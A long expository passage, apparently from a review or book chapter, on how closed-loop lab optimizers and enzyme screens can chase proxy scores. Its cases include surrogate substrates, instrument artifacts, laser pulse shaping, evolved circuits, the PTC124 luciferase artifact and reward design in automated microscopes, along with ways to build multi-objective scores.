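*Random mutagenesis to enhance the activity of subtilisin in organic solvents* (1992), from Arnold's group, analyzes a variant of subtilisin, an enzyme that cuts proteins. The test substrate was a chain of four amino acids with a negatively charged succinyl group at one end and a colored group, which the enzyme cuts off, at the other. Part of the variant's improvement came from a positive charge it had gained, which attracted the succinyl group. Ordinary proteins lack that group, so this part of the gain might not carry over to them.

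*Real-Time Detection of a Self-Replicating RNA Enzyme* shows how large such an effect can be. Researchers evolved an RNA enzyme to join pieces of RNA that carried a fluorescent dye. Its rate on dyed RNA rose from 0.0013 to 0.11 per minute, about 85-fold, while its rate on undyed RNA fell from 1.4 to 0.25 per minute. The experiment succeeded because the researchers wanted an enzyme that tolerated the dye. If they had used the dye only for convenience and wanted an enzyme for undyed RNA, the same experiment would have made the enzyme 82% slower at its intended task.

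*Improved Activity of a Thermophilic Cellulase, Cel5A, from Thermotoga maritima* (Chen, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) describes a search for an enzyme that breaks down the cellulose in switchgrass, a biofuel crop. A robot screened 20,000 variants on a proxy for switchgrass, a model substrate made of chemically modified cellulose that dissolves in water. Twelve variants were 25–42% more active on this substrate than the original enzyme, but only three of the twelve were also better on pretreated switchgrass, by 13–30%.

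An enzyme can reach dissolved cellulose from all sides, but in solid plant matter it must reach an exposed surface. The screen also lasted 30 minutes and the switchgrass test 18 hours, so endurance may have mattered more on switchgrass. The study measured a divergence between the two tests, but its search was a single round of random mutation, not a closed loop. The screen still led to three better enzymes. However, the team tested only the twelve winners on switchgrass, so nobody knows whether the screen had discarded better ones.

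A model substrate can work well for some enzymes and fail for others. Researchers who want to recycle PET, the plastic in drink bottles, often test enzymes on small soluble molecules that contain the same type of chemical bond. *Development of a Vibrio natriegens-Based Plate-Clearing Assay for Rapid Screening* (Troøyen, Bolstad and colleagues, 2026) compared two variants of a fungal enzyme with the natural version, which scores 1 in each column.

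| Variant | Dye-releasing substrate, 20 °C | Soluble PET fragment, 40 °C | PET film, 40 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| T45P | 3.5 | 0.7 | 3 |
| L182A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

The dye test predicted the results on PET film well. The soluble fragment is chemically closer to PET than the dye is, but T45P initially broke it down more slowly than the natural enzyme did. Troøyen and colleagues think T45P does well on film because it prevents the buildup of an intermediate that slows these enzymes down. This would matter more over the 16 hours of the film test than in the first minutes of a reaction.

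The dye test ranked a different enzyme, LCC-ICCG, last, even though it is one of the most successful PET-degrading enzymes known. This is probably because LCC-ICCG works best at about 50–70 °C and the test was at 20 °C.

Another dye test did not detect an improvement in PET breakdown. *Increased cytoplasmic expression of PETase enzymes in E. coli* reports that engineered enzymes had about the same catalytic efficiency as the natural one on a dye-releasing substrate at 25 °C, but on PET particles at 37 °C, the best of them released more than three times as much product in a day as the natural one did.

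The direct remedy is to make the screen more like the final use. *Hypocrea jecorina CEL6A protein engineering* describes a team that screened cellulose-degrading enzymes in the same fungus that would later manufacture them, so that a variant's advantage wouldn't disappear in production. The team spent years preparing for this, because they needed a strain that grew reproducibly in tiny wells and secreted few other proteins. The fungus's own enzymes could otherwise have interfered with the readings.

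### What SAMPLE's heat test left out

*Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape* (Rapp, Bremer and Romero, 2024) describes how a closed-loop platform, SAMPLE, engineered enzymes that split sugars from larger molecules. The platform assembled genes from ready-made pieces of DNA, produced the enzymes in a cell extract and measured their heat resistance. A Bayesian algorithm then chose the next three sequences. Four independent runs of 20 rounds each found enzymes at least 12 °C more heat-resistant than the six natural ones they started from.

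The scalar objective was T₅₀, the temperature at which ten minutes of heating permanently inactivates half of the enzyme. If a₀ is the activity of an unheated sample and g(T) is the share that survives heating to temperature T, the remaining activity is

a(T) = a₀ · g(T), and T₅₀ is the temperature at which g(T) = ½.

Because a₀ drops out, samples with different amounts of enzyme can be compared. But an enzyme that works at a fifth of the normal speed can have the same T₅₀ as a fast one, as long as its activity is detectable above the background. The objective also left out survival beyond ten minutes. It left out activity on natural sugars too, because the test used a substrate that releases a fluorescent dye.

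The researchers then produced the four selected enzymes in bacteria and tested them by hand. The best two were nearly 10 °C more heat-resistant than the best natural enzyme, a smaller gain than in the automated tests. Rapp and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to differences in how they produced and tested the enzymes, though the optimizer's curse may also have contributed. All four enzymes worked about as fast as the natural ones, so there was no sign that selecting for T₅₀ had reduced speed.

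Rapp and colleagues suggest that requiring measurable activity helped preserve speed. The search space may also have helped, because the winners consisted entirely of pieces of natural enzymes. However, the speed test used a similar fluorescent substrate, so it didn't measure how the winners perform on natural sugars.

A quantity left out of the objective can decline during optimization. *In the Light of Directed Evolution* (Bloom and Arnold, 2009) describes a project that selected an enzyme for activity on smaller and smaller hydrocarbons, down to propane, without regard to stability. Activity rose and stability fell until the protein could tolerate few further mutations, and progress stopped. The group then selected stabilizing mutations, after which it could raise activity again.

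### A recipe optimized on a glowing protein

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes a much larger campaign that optimized the recipe for making a protein without changing the protein. The campaign used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells by supplying an extract of broken-open bacteria with DNA and other ingredients. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 designed the recipes, and robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tested them. The campaign covered 29,527 recipes in six rounds over six months. Its objective was to minimize the cost of ingredients per gram of protein.

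The test protein was superfolder green fluorescent protein, which is quick to measure because it glows. The best recipe made it for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the previous record, and raised the yield from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per liter. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes this as a "40% reduction in protein production cost", which sounds more general than the result, since only one protein was tested.

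The objective was

cost per gram = (F + R) / Y,

where F is the cost of extract and DNA per liter, R is the cost of the other ingredients and Y is the yield. In the previous record, F made up over 90% of the total. The new protocol fixed the amounts of extract and DNA at lower levels than the record recipe had used, so part of the saving came from choices the model didn't make. With F fixed, the main way left to reduce the score was to raise Y. In practice, the loop was mostly maximizing the yield of one fluorescent protein.

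People also improved the DNA and the extract after the third round and gave the model the paper describing the previous record, so the gain can't all be credited to the search.

Smith and colleagues tried one of the top recipes, which cost $466 a gram, on twelve other proteins to see whether the results carried over. Six were visible on a gel, a standard but not very sensitive test, and nine were detectable with a more sensitive one. They conclude that some proteins may need further optimization.

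The test protein is engineered to fold unusually easily, so a recipe that helped difficult proteins fold would have scored little higher for it. But some of the twelve proteins may be hard to make with any recipe. Testing an early recipe on the same twelve would show whether the optimization had helped them, harmed them or made no difference.

The vessel also mattered. The loop ran in 384-well plates, but the record figures come from later tests in 2-milliliter tubes. Each well or tube held 20 microliters of liquid. The figures in the last column of the table are calculated on the assumption that a liter of each recipe costs the same in either vessel.

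| Recipe | Yield in tubes (g/L) | Yield in wells (g/L) | Cost per gram in tubes | Cost per gram in wells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous record | 2.39 | about 0.25 | $698 | $6,700 |
| Cheapest in tubes | 3.04 | 0.29 | $422 | $4,400 |
| Third cheapest in tubes | 3.04 | 0.72 | $430 | $1,800 |
| Tested on other proteins | 2.77 | 0.78 | $466 | $1,700 |

The well readings for the last two recipes varied a lot between repeats, so the ranking of those two is unreliable. Both still look much better in wells than the recipe that did best in tubes. Smith and colleagues think the vessels differ mainly in how much oxygen reaches the liquid. The tubes have five times as much surface per unit of volume, and the team shook them but not most of the plates.

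A laboratory that makes proteins in plates should therefore choose a different recipe from one that uses tubes. The loop may also have rejected recipes that need plenty of oxygen, because they would have scored badly in wells and never been tested in tubes. The team partly addressed this from the fourth round by retesting leading recipes in larger wells and giving the results to the model. The tube yields still beat the previous record, so this isn't evidence of a Goodhart effect, but the search may have missed the best recipe for tubes because it scored recipes in wells.

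### Why larger vessels change the best recipe

Moving from a droplet or vial to an industrial reactor changes the conditions much more than moving from a well to a tube. A reaction produces heat throughout the liquid but loses it only through the walls. A cylinder of diameter d has a wall area per unit volume of 4/d, so a tank 1 meter across has a thousandth as much wall area per liter as a tube 1 millimeter across.

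Suppose a reaction in an organic solvent releases 100 kilojoules per liter over ten minutes. In a tube of radius r with walls at a constant temperature, the center is warmer than the walls by

ΔT = q r² / (4k),

where q is the heat released per second per unit of volume and k is the liquid's thermal conductivity. For the 1-millimeter tube, this comes to less than 0.1 °C. If none of the heat escaped, the liquid would warm by about 55 °C. A stirred, cooled tank falls somewhere between these extremes. The problem is worst for fast, concentrated recipes, which are also the ones a search for output per hour tends to favor.

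Mixing also changes between a droplet and a tank. The time a molecule takes to diffuse a distance x is roughly x²/(2D), where D is typically about 0.001 square millimeters per second for a small molecule. At that rate, a molecule takes about 5 seconds to diffuse a tenth of a millimeter and 14 hours to diffuse a centimeter. Large vessels therefore depend on stirring, which can take many seconds to blend a tank. If the reaction takes only one second, most of it happens near the inlet, where one ingredient is in excess and unwanted by-products can form. A slower recipe that did worse in the droplet may therefore give a purer product in the tank.

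For reactions driven by light, the share of light that reaches depth x is

10^(−αx),

where α rises in proportion to the concentration of the light-absorbing catalyst. If α is 1 per centimeter, 79% of the light passes through a 1-millimeter tube, so doubling the catalyst captures nearly twice as much of it. In a vessel 10 centimeters deep, the first centimeter already absorbs 90% of the light. Doubling the catalyst there mostly makes the lit layer thinner, so a loop that runs in a thin tube will tend to choose more catalyst than the large vessel can use.

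Flow chemistry, which pumps the mixture through narrow tubing, avoids much of this. A team can make more product by running for longer or adding parallel tubes of the same width, so heat and light travel the same distances and mixing happens over the same distance. Parallel tubes need more pumps and an even flow through each, and solids can block them. If the factory will use a stirred tank anyway, the team can imitate it in the laboratory by adding ingredients slowly or letting the temperature rise as it would in the tank. The loop then runs more slowly but selects recipes under more realistic conditions.

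### Rewarding recipes that work more widely

Another response is to score each recipe on several substrates or under several conditions, so that a recipe can't score well by suiting only one. This takes more experiments per recipe. If Smith and colleagues had tested every recipe on all 13 proteins with the same number of reactions, they could have tried about 2,300 recipes instead of 29,527. Measuring the other twelve proteins would also have taken extra work, because they needed an added tag for the sensitive test. A team can save experiments by testing each recipe on a few substrates and using the surrogate model to predict the rest, but this works only if similar substrates respond similarly.

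The team also has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose recipe A yields 90%, 90% and 0% on three substrates, while recipe B yields 55% on each. A has the higher average, 60% against 55%, but fails completely on one substrate. Scoring each recipe by its worst result favors B, but one faulty measurement can then give a good recipe a low score. If one substrate doesn't react under any conditions, this method scores every recipe zero, and the optimizer can't distinguish between them.

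A general recipe is also likely to work less well for any particular substrate than one tailored to it. That is a reasonable trade-off for a laboratory that makes hundreds of different proteins, but not for a factory that makes only one.

A team can instead reuse the search method and find new conditions for each substrate. In *Optimized Machine Learning for Autonomous Enzymatic Reaction Intensification in a Self‐Driving Lab*, Putz, Teetz and colleagues (2025) tested one enzyme on ABTS, a model substrate that changes color. They used the data to simulate more than 10,000 campaigns and choose a Bayesian algorithm, then ran it on several pairs of enzymes and substrates. Each pair got its own conditions but required a separate campaign.

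The objective in those campaigns was the initial reaction rate, which, like the catalysts' activity scores, doesn't account for lifetime. Measuring the rate on more substrates wouldn't change that. For the enzyme tested on ABTS, the rate was highest at a fairly high concentration of hydrogen peroxide, which the reaction needs but which can also damage enzymes of this type.

A larger panel of substrates does not help much if they all differ from the real substrate in the same way. The two dye-releasing substrates in the PET studies are small, soluble molecules, and both tests were run at 25 °C or below. Averaging the two results would still be a poor guide to how an enzyme breaks down solid plastic at 60 °C. A single test on PET film at that temperature would probably be more informative than tests on several more dye-releasing substrates.

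## Signals produced by the instrument instead of the sample

In the enzyme and protein campaigns, the instruments measured the right thing under the wrong conditions. An instrument can also give a high reading that has little to do with the sample. A lamp may brighten, a wire may pick up a signal from the next bench, or a test compound may act on the reporter that produces the signal and not on the biology behind it. The effect on a search depends on whether the algorithm's choices can make the artifact larger. For a recipe x, write

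score = V(x) + A(x) + e,

where V is the true value and the error again has a repeatable part, A, and a part that differs each time, e.

If A is the same for every recipe, the artifact only adds noise. A flickering lamp, for example, raises some readings and lowers others, whatever is in the sample. This noise wastes experiments and inflates the winning recipe's score, but it gives the algorithm no pattern to follow.

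If A varies with the recipe, the search can raise the score by raising A, as with the ingredient that made films spread past the edge of their discs. The search is then exploiting an artifact, which requires no intent.

A recording fault occurs when the stored number is wrong for reasons unrelated to the recipe. For example, software might attach a reading to the wrong sample. The power failure that gave one of Ada's films 3.5 times the best valid score was a recording fault, because it could have happened during any measurement. An optimizer can exploit a recording fault only if certain recipes trigger it, for example if a program stores a high default value for every sample too dark to read.

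Repeating the winning recipe exposes noise and most recording faults. Detecting an artifact that the optimizer has exploited takes a different check, such as measuring a blank sample without the active ingredient or remeasuring the original sample with a second instrument that works on another principle.

### Drift

Instrument drift is harder to classify because it depends on time. Chen and colleagues note that instruments drift, reagents age and room conditions change, so an algorithm that assumes a fixed relationship between recipe and result can perform worse as a campaign goes on. Shifts can also be sudden, as when a backlight moved during a campaign measuring droplet contact angles.

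Suppose a detector's sensitivity rises by 0.2% with each experiment. After 60 experiments, readings are about 12% too high. A team with a fixed list of recipes could shuffle the order so that the drift acts like noise, but a closed loop can't do this because it chooses each recipe using earlier results. Its first recipes are often random and its last ones cluster around the current best recipe, so the readings there are the most inflated and the surrogate model overestimates that recipe's performance. Measuring the same reference sample every ten experiments, and dividing the other readings by the reference reading, would remove most of this error.

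Such checks take time away from the search. *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy* (Kalinin, 2026) used stored data from a real microscope to simulate one whose position drifts. A controller had to decide when to take an image, when to measure a spectrum and when to correct its position. Corrections greatly improved positional accuracy but left less time for spectra, so a controller scored only on the number of spectra would do best by never correcting.

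### Laser pulses and the trivial answer

Some of the earliest closed-loop experiments in chemistry had this kind of problem. Chemists hoped to steer molecules with shaped laser pulses, but the right shape is nearly impossible to calculate in advance for a large molecule in a liquid, so they let a learning algorithm find it by experiment. Bardeen, Yakovlev and colleagues (1997), in *Feedback quantum control of molecular electronic population transfer*, used the fluorescence of a dye as feedback for shaping femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ s) pulses.

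Pearson, White and colleagues describe such a loop in *Coherent control using adaptive learning algorithms*. A pulse shaper spreads out the colors in a short pulse, adjusts the strength and timing of each, and recombines them. The algorithm starts with about 60 random pulse shapes, fires each at the sample and ranks them by one measured signal. The higher a shape scores, the more likely it is to become a parent of the next generation. The algorithm makes new shapes by mixing two parents' settings or changing a few settings at random, and it keeps the best old shapes unchanged. The shaper could produce 2¹⁶⁰⁰ different pulses, too many to test one by one.

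The trouble arises when a molecule has to absorb several photons at once. The rate of an n-photon process is proportional to the light's intensity raised to the power n. A pulse of energy U and duration T has an intensity of about U/T and acts for a time T, so

signal ∝ (U/T)ⁿ · T = Uⁿ / Tⁿ⁻¹.

At fixed pulse energy, halving the pulse duration doubles a two-photon signal and quadruples a three-photon one. The algorithm can therefore raise the score by making the pulse as short as possible, which would work for almost any molecule.

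The fluorescence in such an experiment comes from the sample, so it isn't strictly an artifact. But the increase comes from the laser, and the researchers learn nothing about the molecule from it.

Intensity alone did not always explain which pulse worked best. Bardeen (1998) reports that the most effective pulse used full power and the full range of colors, but its low frequencies arrived well before the high ones, which made the pulse longer than it had to be.

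### Dividing by a reference signal

Brixner, Damrauer and colleagues (2003), in *Liquid-phase adaptive femtosecond quantum control*, removed the trivial answer by changing the score. They were exciting a ruthenium compound dissolved in methanol, with an algorithm that adjusted 128 settings of the pulse. They also sent the light through a thin crystal that combines pairs of photons into single photons of twice the frequency, called second-harmonic light. This is a two-photon process too, so its signal also varies as U²/T. The new score was

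molecular emission / second-harmonic light,

and the common factor cancels. Making the pulse shorter no longer helps, and the ratio rises only if a shape suits the molecule better than it suits the crystal.

A ratio creates another shortcut, because it also rises when the denominator falls. Suppose a good pulse gives an emission of 60 and a reference signal of 30, for a score of 2. A weak pulse gives an emission of 1 and a true reference signal of 0.5, also for a score of 2. If noise lowers that reference reading to 0.1, the weak pulse scores 10. *Laboratory Transferability of Optimally Shaped Laser Pulses for Quantum Control* (2013) reports one way to block this. In its experiment on splitting halogen ions from molecules, any pulse whose denominator signal fell below a threshold scored zero.

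*Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011) treated ion count and second-harmonic light as separate objectives instead of combining them. The experiment ionized nitromethane, which takes about eight photons per molecule, so intensity dominated the result. The algorithm searched for a Pareto front, maximizing the number of ions while minimizing the second-harmonic light raised to the power 2.5. This exponent came from the unshaped pulse and serves as a baseline. If a pulse produces half as much second-harmonic light, intensity alone would give 0.5²·⁵, or 18%, as many ions. If it produces 40% as many, its shape has an effect that dimming the laser would not. A weak pulse can still be at one end of the front, but it can't displace the other pulses on it.

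### When the best pulse was not the most intense

In *Spectral phase effects on nonlinear resonant photochemistry of 1,3-cyclohexadiene in solution*, Carroll, Pearson and colleagues (2006) used an algorithm that avoided the trivial answer, the shortest pulse, without dividing by a reference signal. Cyclohexadiene is a ring-shaped molecule that opens into a chain, hexatriene, when it absorbs enough energy. At the laser's wavelength this takes at least three photons, so the team expected the shortest pulse to produce the most hexatriene. The best pulses were longer, usually with the high frequencies arriving first, and produced up to twice as much hexatriene as the shortest pulse.

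The score was the amount of ultraviolet light that the sample absorbed between 260 and 280 nanometers, where hexatriene absorbs. The hexane solvent also contributed to the score, because intense pulses broke it into fragments that absorbed over a broad range including this band. The problem was worse in cyclohexane, because the laser made small amounts of hexatriene from the solvent itself. An optimization loop run in cyclohexane could have increased the amount of hexatriene made from the solvent instead of from the intended starting material.

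To discourage solvent damage, Carroll and colleagues tried a second score that subtracted the absorption between 280 and 300 nanometers. The table compares the two scores in one series of experiments, relative to the shortest pulse.

| Score | Hexatriene signal | Solvent background |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption at 260–280 nm | About +100% | About +13% |
| The same, minus absorption at 280–300 nm | About +5% | About −50% |

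Optimizing the corrected score produced a cleaner pulse, but optimizing the contaminated score yielded more hexatriene. Results varied between experiments. In another series, the correction reduced the background by a third and the product by a similar amount. On a different laser, a pulse found with the corrected score more than doubled the absorption at two wavelengths typical of hexatriene.

Two further checks helped to separate product from background. The team compared each tested pulse's calculated intensity with its score. When they measured absorption one nanosecond after the pulse, more intense pulses tended to score slightly higher. This correlation was gone after 12 nanoseconds, which suggests that it came from short-lived solvent fragments. The team also confirmed the extra hexatriene by exposing fresh samples to the winning pulses and recording full spectra afterwards. Selecting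 for the score therefore increased hexatriene production even though the solvent inflated the score, so this was not a Goodhart effect.

### Circuits that used their surroundings

Search algorithms have found much stranger solutions when evolving electronic hardware. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described one in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). He used a genetic algorithm to configure a block of 100 cells on a chip whose internal connections can be rewired by software. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone without a clock. A computer loaded each candidate circuit onto the physical chip, played both tones and scored the circuit by how much its output voltage differed between them.

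After a few thousand generations, the circuit did the task almost perfectly. But it depended on some cells that had no wired path to the output, and holding those cells in a constant state made it perform worse. The cells presumably acted through unintended electrical effects, such as coupling between neighboring parts. The circuit also performed worse when Thompson loaded the design onto another part of the same chip, and it became unreliable outside the temperature range in which it had evolved.

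This was a success by Thompson's own standard, because he had removed the usual design rules to see whether evolution could use the chip's physics. A manufacturer who needed the design to work on a million chips would judge it differently. The score measured performance on one block of one chip and did not penalize circuits for depending on that block.

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported a clearer case of exploitation in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002). They used a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly repeating signal, on a board where software could connect transistors in different ways. One successful circuit used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up radio waves from nearby computers, and amplified those waves instead of generating its own signal. Its output oscillated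 as required only while the computers were on.

This was a closed loop, because the algorithm used a physical measurement of each circuit to choose the next. The artifact also varied with the design, since some arrangements of transistors received the radio waves better than others. The researchers identified the source themselves, which makes this a measured divergence. Separating the proxy from the goal didn't require a subtle test, because an oscillator has to work without other equipment nearby.

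Bird and Layzell treated the result as a discovery about how new sensors can evolve. It was useful in that respect, because the search found a way to detect radio waves although it had not been set up to find one. An engineer might have shielded the board from the start, which would have prevented both the failure and the discovery.

### A drug candidate that stabilized the reporter

Artifacts can also arise inside a biological test. PTC Therapeutics developed PTC124, later called ataluren, for diseases caused by nonsense mutations. Such a mutation puts a stop signal in the middle of a gene, so the cell makes a shortened protein that doesn't work. The company wanted a drug that would help the cell read through the false stop signal.

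Welch and colleagues put a false stop signal into the gene for firefly luciferase, an enzyme that produces light. If a compound helped the cell read through the signal, the cell would make complete luciferase and glow. *PTC124 targets genetic disorders caused by nonsense mutations* (2007) reports that they screened about 800,000 compounds and chemically improved the best hits, and that PTC124 restored a missing muscle protein in cells and mice.

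Auld and colleagues proposed another explanation for the glow in *Mechanism of PTC124 activity in cell-based luciferase assays of nonsense codon suppression* (2009). They found that PTC124 binds to firefly luciferase and inhibits it. An inhibitor sounds as though it should make cells dimmer, but binding can also protect an enzyme from breaking down. In a steady state,

amount of enzyme = production rate × half-life / ln 2,

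so a compound that triples the enzyme's half-life triples the amount in the cell, with no extra read-through. The chemicals that researchers add to measure the light can then displace the inhibitor, and the larger stock of enzyme glows more brightly. When Auld and colleagues used a luciferase from a sea pansy, which is unrelated to the firefly enzyme, PTC124 had no such effect.

In a reply the same year, Peltz and colleagues at the company argued that the case for PTC124 (ataluren) didn't rest on firefly luciferase results, and cited its activity in other tests and in animals. This is a fair response, because an artifact in the screen doesn't prove that a compound lacks the desired effect. Later studies disagree about whether PTC124 has that effect. McElroy and colleagues (2013) found no read-through in a range of reporter tests, although an older read-through drug worked in the same tests.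 Roy and colleagues (2016) reported that PTC124 does promote read-through, and identified which amino acids the cell inserts at the false stop signal.

The European Union conditionally approved ataluren for Duchenne muscular dystrophy in 2014. It declined to renew the approval in 2025 because further trials had not confirmed a benefit. That outcome doesn't settle the dispute about the screen either, since a drug can cause some read-through and still do too little for patients.

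The screen could favor the artifact because a compound that stabilizes luciferase does so in every repeat. Even if only a small fraction of the 800,000 compounds stabilized the enzyme, many false hits could rank near the top, and improving those hits on the same test might increase the stabilization. The case is best graded as a divergence that others found afterwards and the developers disputed. People, not an algorithm, ran the screen and chose the compounds.

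### Reward design in automated microscopes

Microscopists have written about this problem more explicitly than most, and they call it "reward hacking". An automated microscope needs a number to represent image quality, which human operators often judge by eye.

In *Human-in-the-loop*, Kalinin, Liu and colleagues (2023) use "objective" for an experiment's goal, such as making solar materials more stable, and "reward" for a proxy that the microscope can calculate during the session, such as resolution. They name reward hacking, the pursuit of a nominally correct reward that doesn't fit the objective, as a potential problem, but they describe no microscope that had done this. They also suggest a separate "guardian angel" module to predict risks to the instrument.

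A scanning probe microscope moves a fine tip across a surface, forward and then back along the same line. If the two height profiles agree, the tip is probably following the surface. *Machine Learning-Based Reward-Driven Tuning of Scanning Probe Microscopy* (Liu, Proksch and colleagues, 2024) reports that when earlier projects automatically tuned the microscope to maximize this agreement, the resulting settings usually wore out the tip and damaged the sample quickly. It gives no figures. The tip may still have been following the surface, so this looks less like an artifact than a score that left out wear and damage.

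Their own reward has four parts, which favor agreement between the two profiles, a gentle regime in which attractive forces dominate, a tip close to the surface, and strong contrast in height. The software multiplies the first three and adds the fourth. The gentleness part is the logarithm of the ratio of gentle to harsh points along the line, with a minimum of 1. It equals about 4.6 if 99% of the points are gentle and 1 if most are harsh. Mostly harsh settings therefore make the product about 4.6 times smaller than 99% gentle ones would, but they aren't forbidden, so much better agreement could in principle outweigh the penalty.

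People also limited the search by setting the allowed range of tapping strength according to tip type and sample roughness, and by steering the algorithm toward gentler settings. With these safeguards, the loop found settings that gave sharp images of water droplets, which even experienced operators find difficult to image. The whole image stayed in the gentle regime. This is encouraging, but the regime was part of the reward, so counting how many scans a tip lasts would be a more independent test.

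More recent work tests two definitions of a good image against each other. Pratiush, Houston and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Optimizing Electron Microscope*, tuned the lenses of an electron microscope, which can otherwise blur the beam. One score was contrast:

contrast = σ / μ,

where μ is the average brightness of the pixels and σ is their standard deviation. The other measured how much fine, repeating detail the image contained, as a sign that the microscope was resolving the rows of atoms in a crystal. Bayesian optimization searched for the Pareto front between the two.

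On a real sample of gold nanoparticles, the setting with the highest measured contrast was out of focus and didn't resolve the rows of atoms, while a setting with slightly lower contrast did. Pratiush and colleagues add that an algorithm optimizing only contrast might have settled on the blurred setting. This is plausible, but they didn't run that search.

In simulations, the setting that maximized the second score gave a noisy image full of artifacts. Random noise contains detail at every scale, so a formula that adds up fine detail counts some noise as structure. Noise also raises contrast. If each pixel collects N electrons on average, random variation in their number alone gives a contrast of 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 electrons and 0.5 for 4. A search that could also dim the beam might therefore raise both scores by making the image worse. Pairing two measures gives better protection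 when different faults inflate them.

A microscope's reward can even come from the software's confidence. In another part of the 2026 study on stored data, Kalinin rewarded a controller for reducing a model's uncertainty about a sample, then used measurements hidden from the controller to check whether the model's predictions were improving. For two types of model, a fall in uncertainty at a given step had little connection with a fall in error. For a third, a neural network, the connection was negative, so confidence and the reward could rise while predictions got worse. The test involved no new microscope runs, and reducing uncertainty might still help over a longer campaign.

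The evolved radio is the clearest of these cases of a closed loop exploiting an artifact, and it predates the modern self-driving laboratory. The microscope studies provide one general report of damaging settings, one measured conflict between two scores, and several warnings. It is hard to say how often current laboratories have the same problem, because a loop that neither measures a blank nor uses a second instrument would record an exploited artifact as a good result.

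## Multiple objectives, constraints and independent checks

When the highest-scoring catalyst dissolves or an automated microscope wears out its tip, it often helps to add the missing quantity, such as catalyst stability or tip wear, to the objective. But the expanded objective is still a proxy for the goal, and some failures need a different remedy.

### Weighted sums and ranked objectives

The simplest way to add a quantity to a score is to give it a weight. With one point per milliampere and w points per thousand hours, the two invented catalysts, A (12 milliamperes, 500 hours) and B (9 milliamperes, 3,000 hours), tie at w = 1.2. Another invented catalyst, D, passes 10 milliamperes and lasts 1,200 hours. At that weight, A and B both score 12.6 and D scores 11.4. D also loses at every other weight, although neither A nor B beats it on both objectives. A team that would have preferred D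 can't find it by maximizing a weighted sum.

A fixed weight also assumes that every extra hour is worth the same. Going from 500 to 1,500 hours may make a catalyst usable, while going from 50,000 to 51,000 may hardly matter. A weight that suits familiar catalysts can therefore mislead once the search has moved far beyond them, so the weighted score is another proxy that can fail as the old one did. A ratio has a different weakness because it also rises when its denominator falls, as seen in the laser experiments.

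Haddadnia, Grashoff and Strieth-Kalthoff (2025), in *BoTier*, rank the objectives instead. For two objectives, their score is

score = min(y₁, t₁) + H · min(y₂, t₂),

where y₁ is the more important quantity, t₁ and t₂ are thresholds, and H is 1 if y₁ reaches its threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The second objective counts only after the first is good enough, and exceeding a threshold earns nothing. The table applies this score to the three catalysts, with lifetime in thousands of hours and the second threshold too high for any of them to exceed.

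| Ranking and first threshold | A | B | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime first, at least 2,000 hours | 0.5 | 11 | 1.2 | B |
| Lifetime first, at least 1,000 hours | 0.5 | 10 | 11 | D |
| Current first, at least 11 milliamperes | 11.5 | 9 | 10 | A |

D can now win, but the outcome still depends on numbers somebody chose beforehand. The advantage is that a chemist can defend a minimum of 1,000 hours more easily than a weight of 1.2 points per thousand hours.

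An older ranked score, Chimera, returns to maximizing the first objective once a candidate meets every threshold. The BoTier formula gives all such candidates the same score, which is safer when the first objective is a doubtful proxy because increasing that objective further does not improve the score.

### Searching for a Pareto front

A team that doesn't want to set weights or ranks can search for the whole Pareto front and choose from it afterwards. The algorithm still needs a single number to compare experiments, usually hypervolume. With two objectives, hypervolume is the area that the measured candidates cover on a graph, relative to a reference point that represents a poor result.

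With the reference point at zero current and zero lifetime, catalyst A covers a rectangle of area 12 × 0.5 = 6, and B covers 9 × 3 = 27. The rectangles overlap by 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, so the hypervolume is 28.5. Measuring D would add (10 − 9) × (1.2 − 0.5) = 0.7, so D counts as an improvement under this method, although a weighted sum would not select this compromise.

Expected hypervolume improvement is the average area that an untested recipe would add, given the surrogate model's predictions. Suppose a recipe has a 50% chance of passing 11 milliamperes for 2,000 hours, which would add an area of 2 × 1.5 = 3, and otherwise adds nothing. Its expected improvement is 1.5, so the algorithm tests it before a recipe that is certain to match D.

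The Ada robot used this method to make palladium films by combustion synthesis, in which a dissolved palladium salt reacts with a fuel as it heats up. *A self-driving laboratory advances the Pareto front for material properties* describes the two objectives as high conductivity and a low processing temperature, since many plastics can't withstand much heat. The algorithm adjusted the fuel blend, the fuel-to-oxidizer ratio, the concentration and the temperature. The team ran the campaign four times, for 253 experiments in all. Each time, the researchers picked the first eight recipes by hand and the algorithm chose the rest, which numbered more than 50. All four campaigns showed a clear trade-off between conductivity and temperature. Ada made conductive films at about 190 °C, where earlier work had needed 250 °C.

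The researchers then remade three of the recipes by spray coating, which can cover much larger areas than Ada's droplets. Films sprayed at 191 °C had a conductivity of 1.1 × 10⁵ siemens per meter. Those sprayed at 226 °C reached 2.0 × 10⁶, about 18 times higher and comparable to films made by sputtering, which needs a vacuum. The trade-off between low temperature and high conductivity therefore also held in a more practical process. It helped that one objective, temperature, was set directly and not measured with uncertainty. But the team sprayed the films onto glass, so the test doesn't show how well they would stick to plastic.

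A Pareto search still depends partly on human preferences, because the reference point and the scale of each objective can affect which experiments come next. Liu and Kalinin (2025), in *The Power of the Pareto Front*, used this kind of search to tune a scanning probe microscope. When they multiplied one reward by a weight above 1 in a simulation, the preferred settings moved away from that reward's maximum.

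Such a reversal can happen when a team rescales a reward without rescaling the reference point. Suppose P scores 4 and 2 on two rewards, Q scores 2 and 3.5, and the reference point is at 1 and 1. P covers an area of 3 × 1 = 3 and Q covers 1 × 2.5 = 2.5. If the team multiplies the first reward by 10 but leaves the reference point alone, P covers 39 × 1 = 39 and Q covers 19 × 2.5 = 47.5. Q overtakes P, although Q is worse on the reward the team wanted to emphasize.

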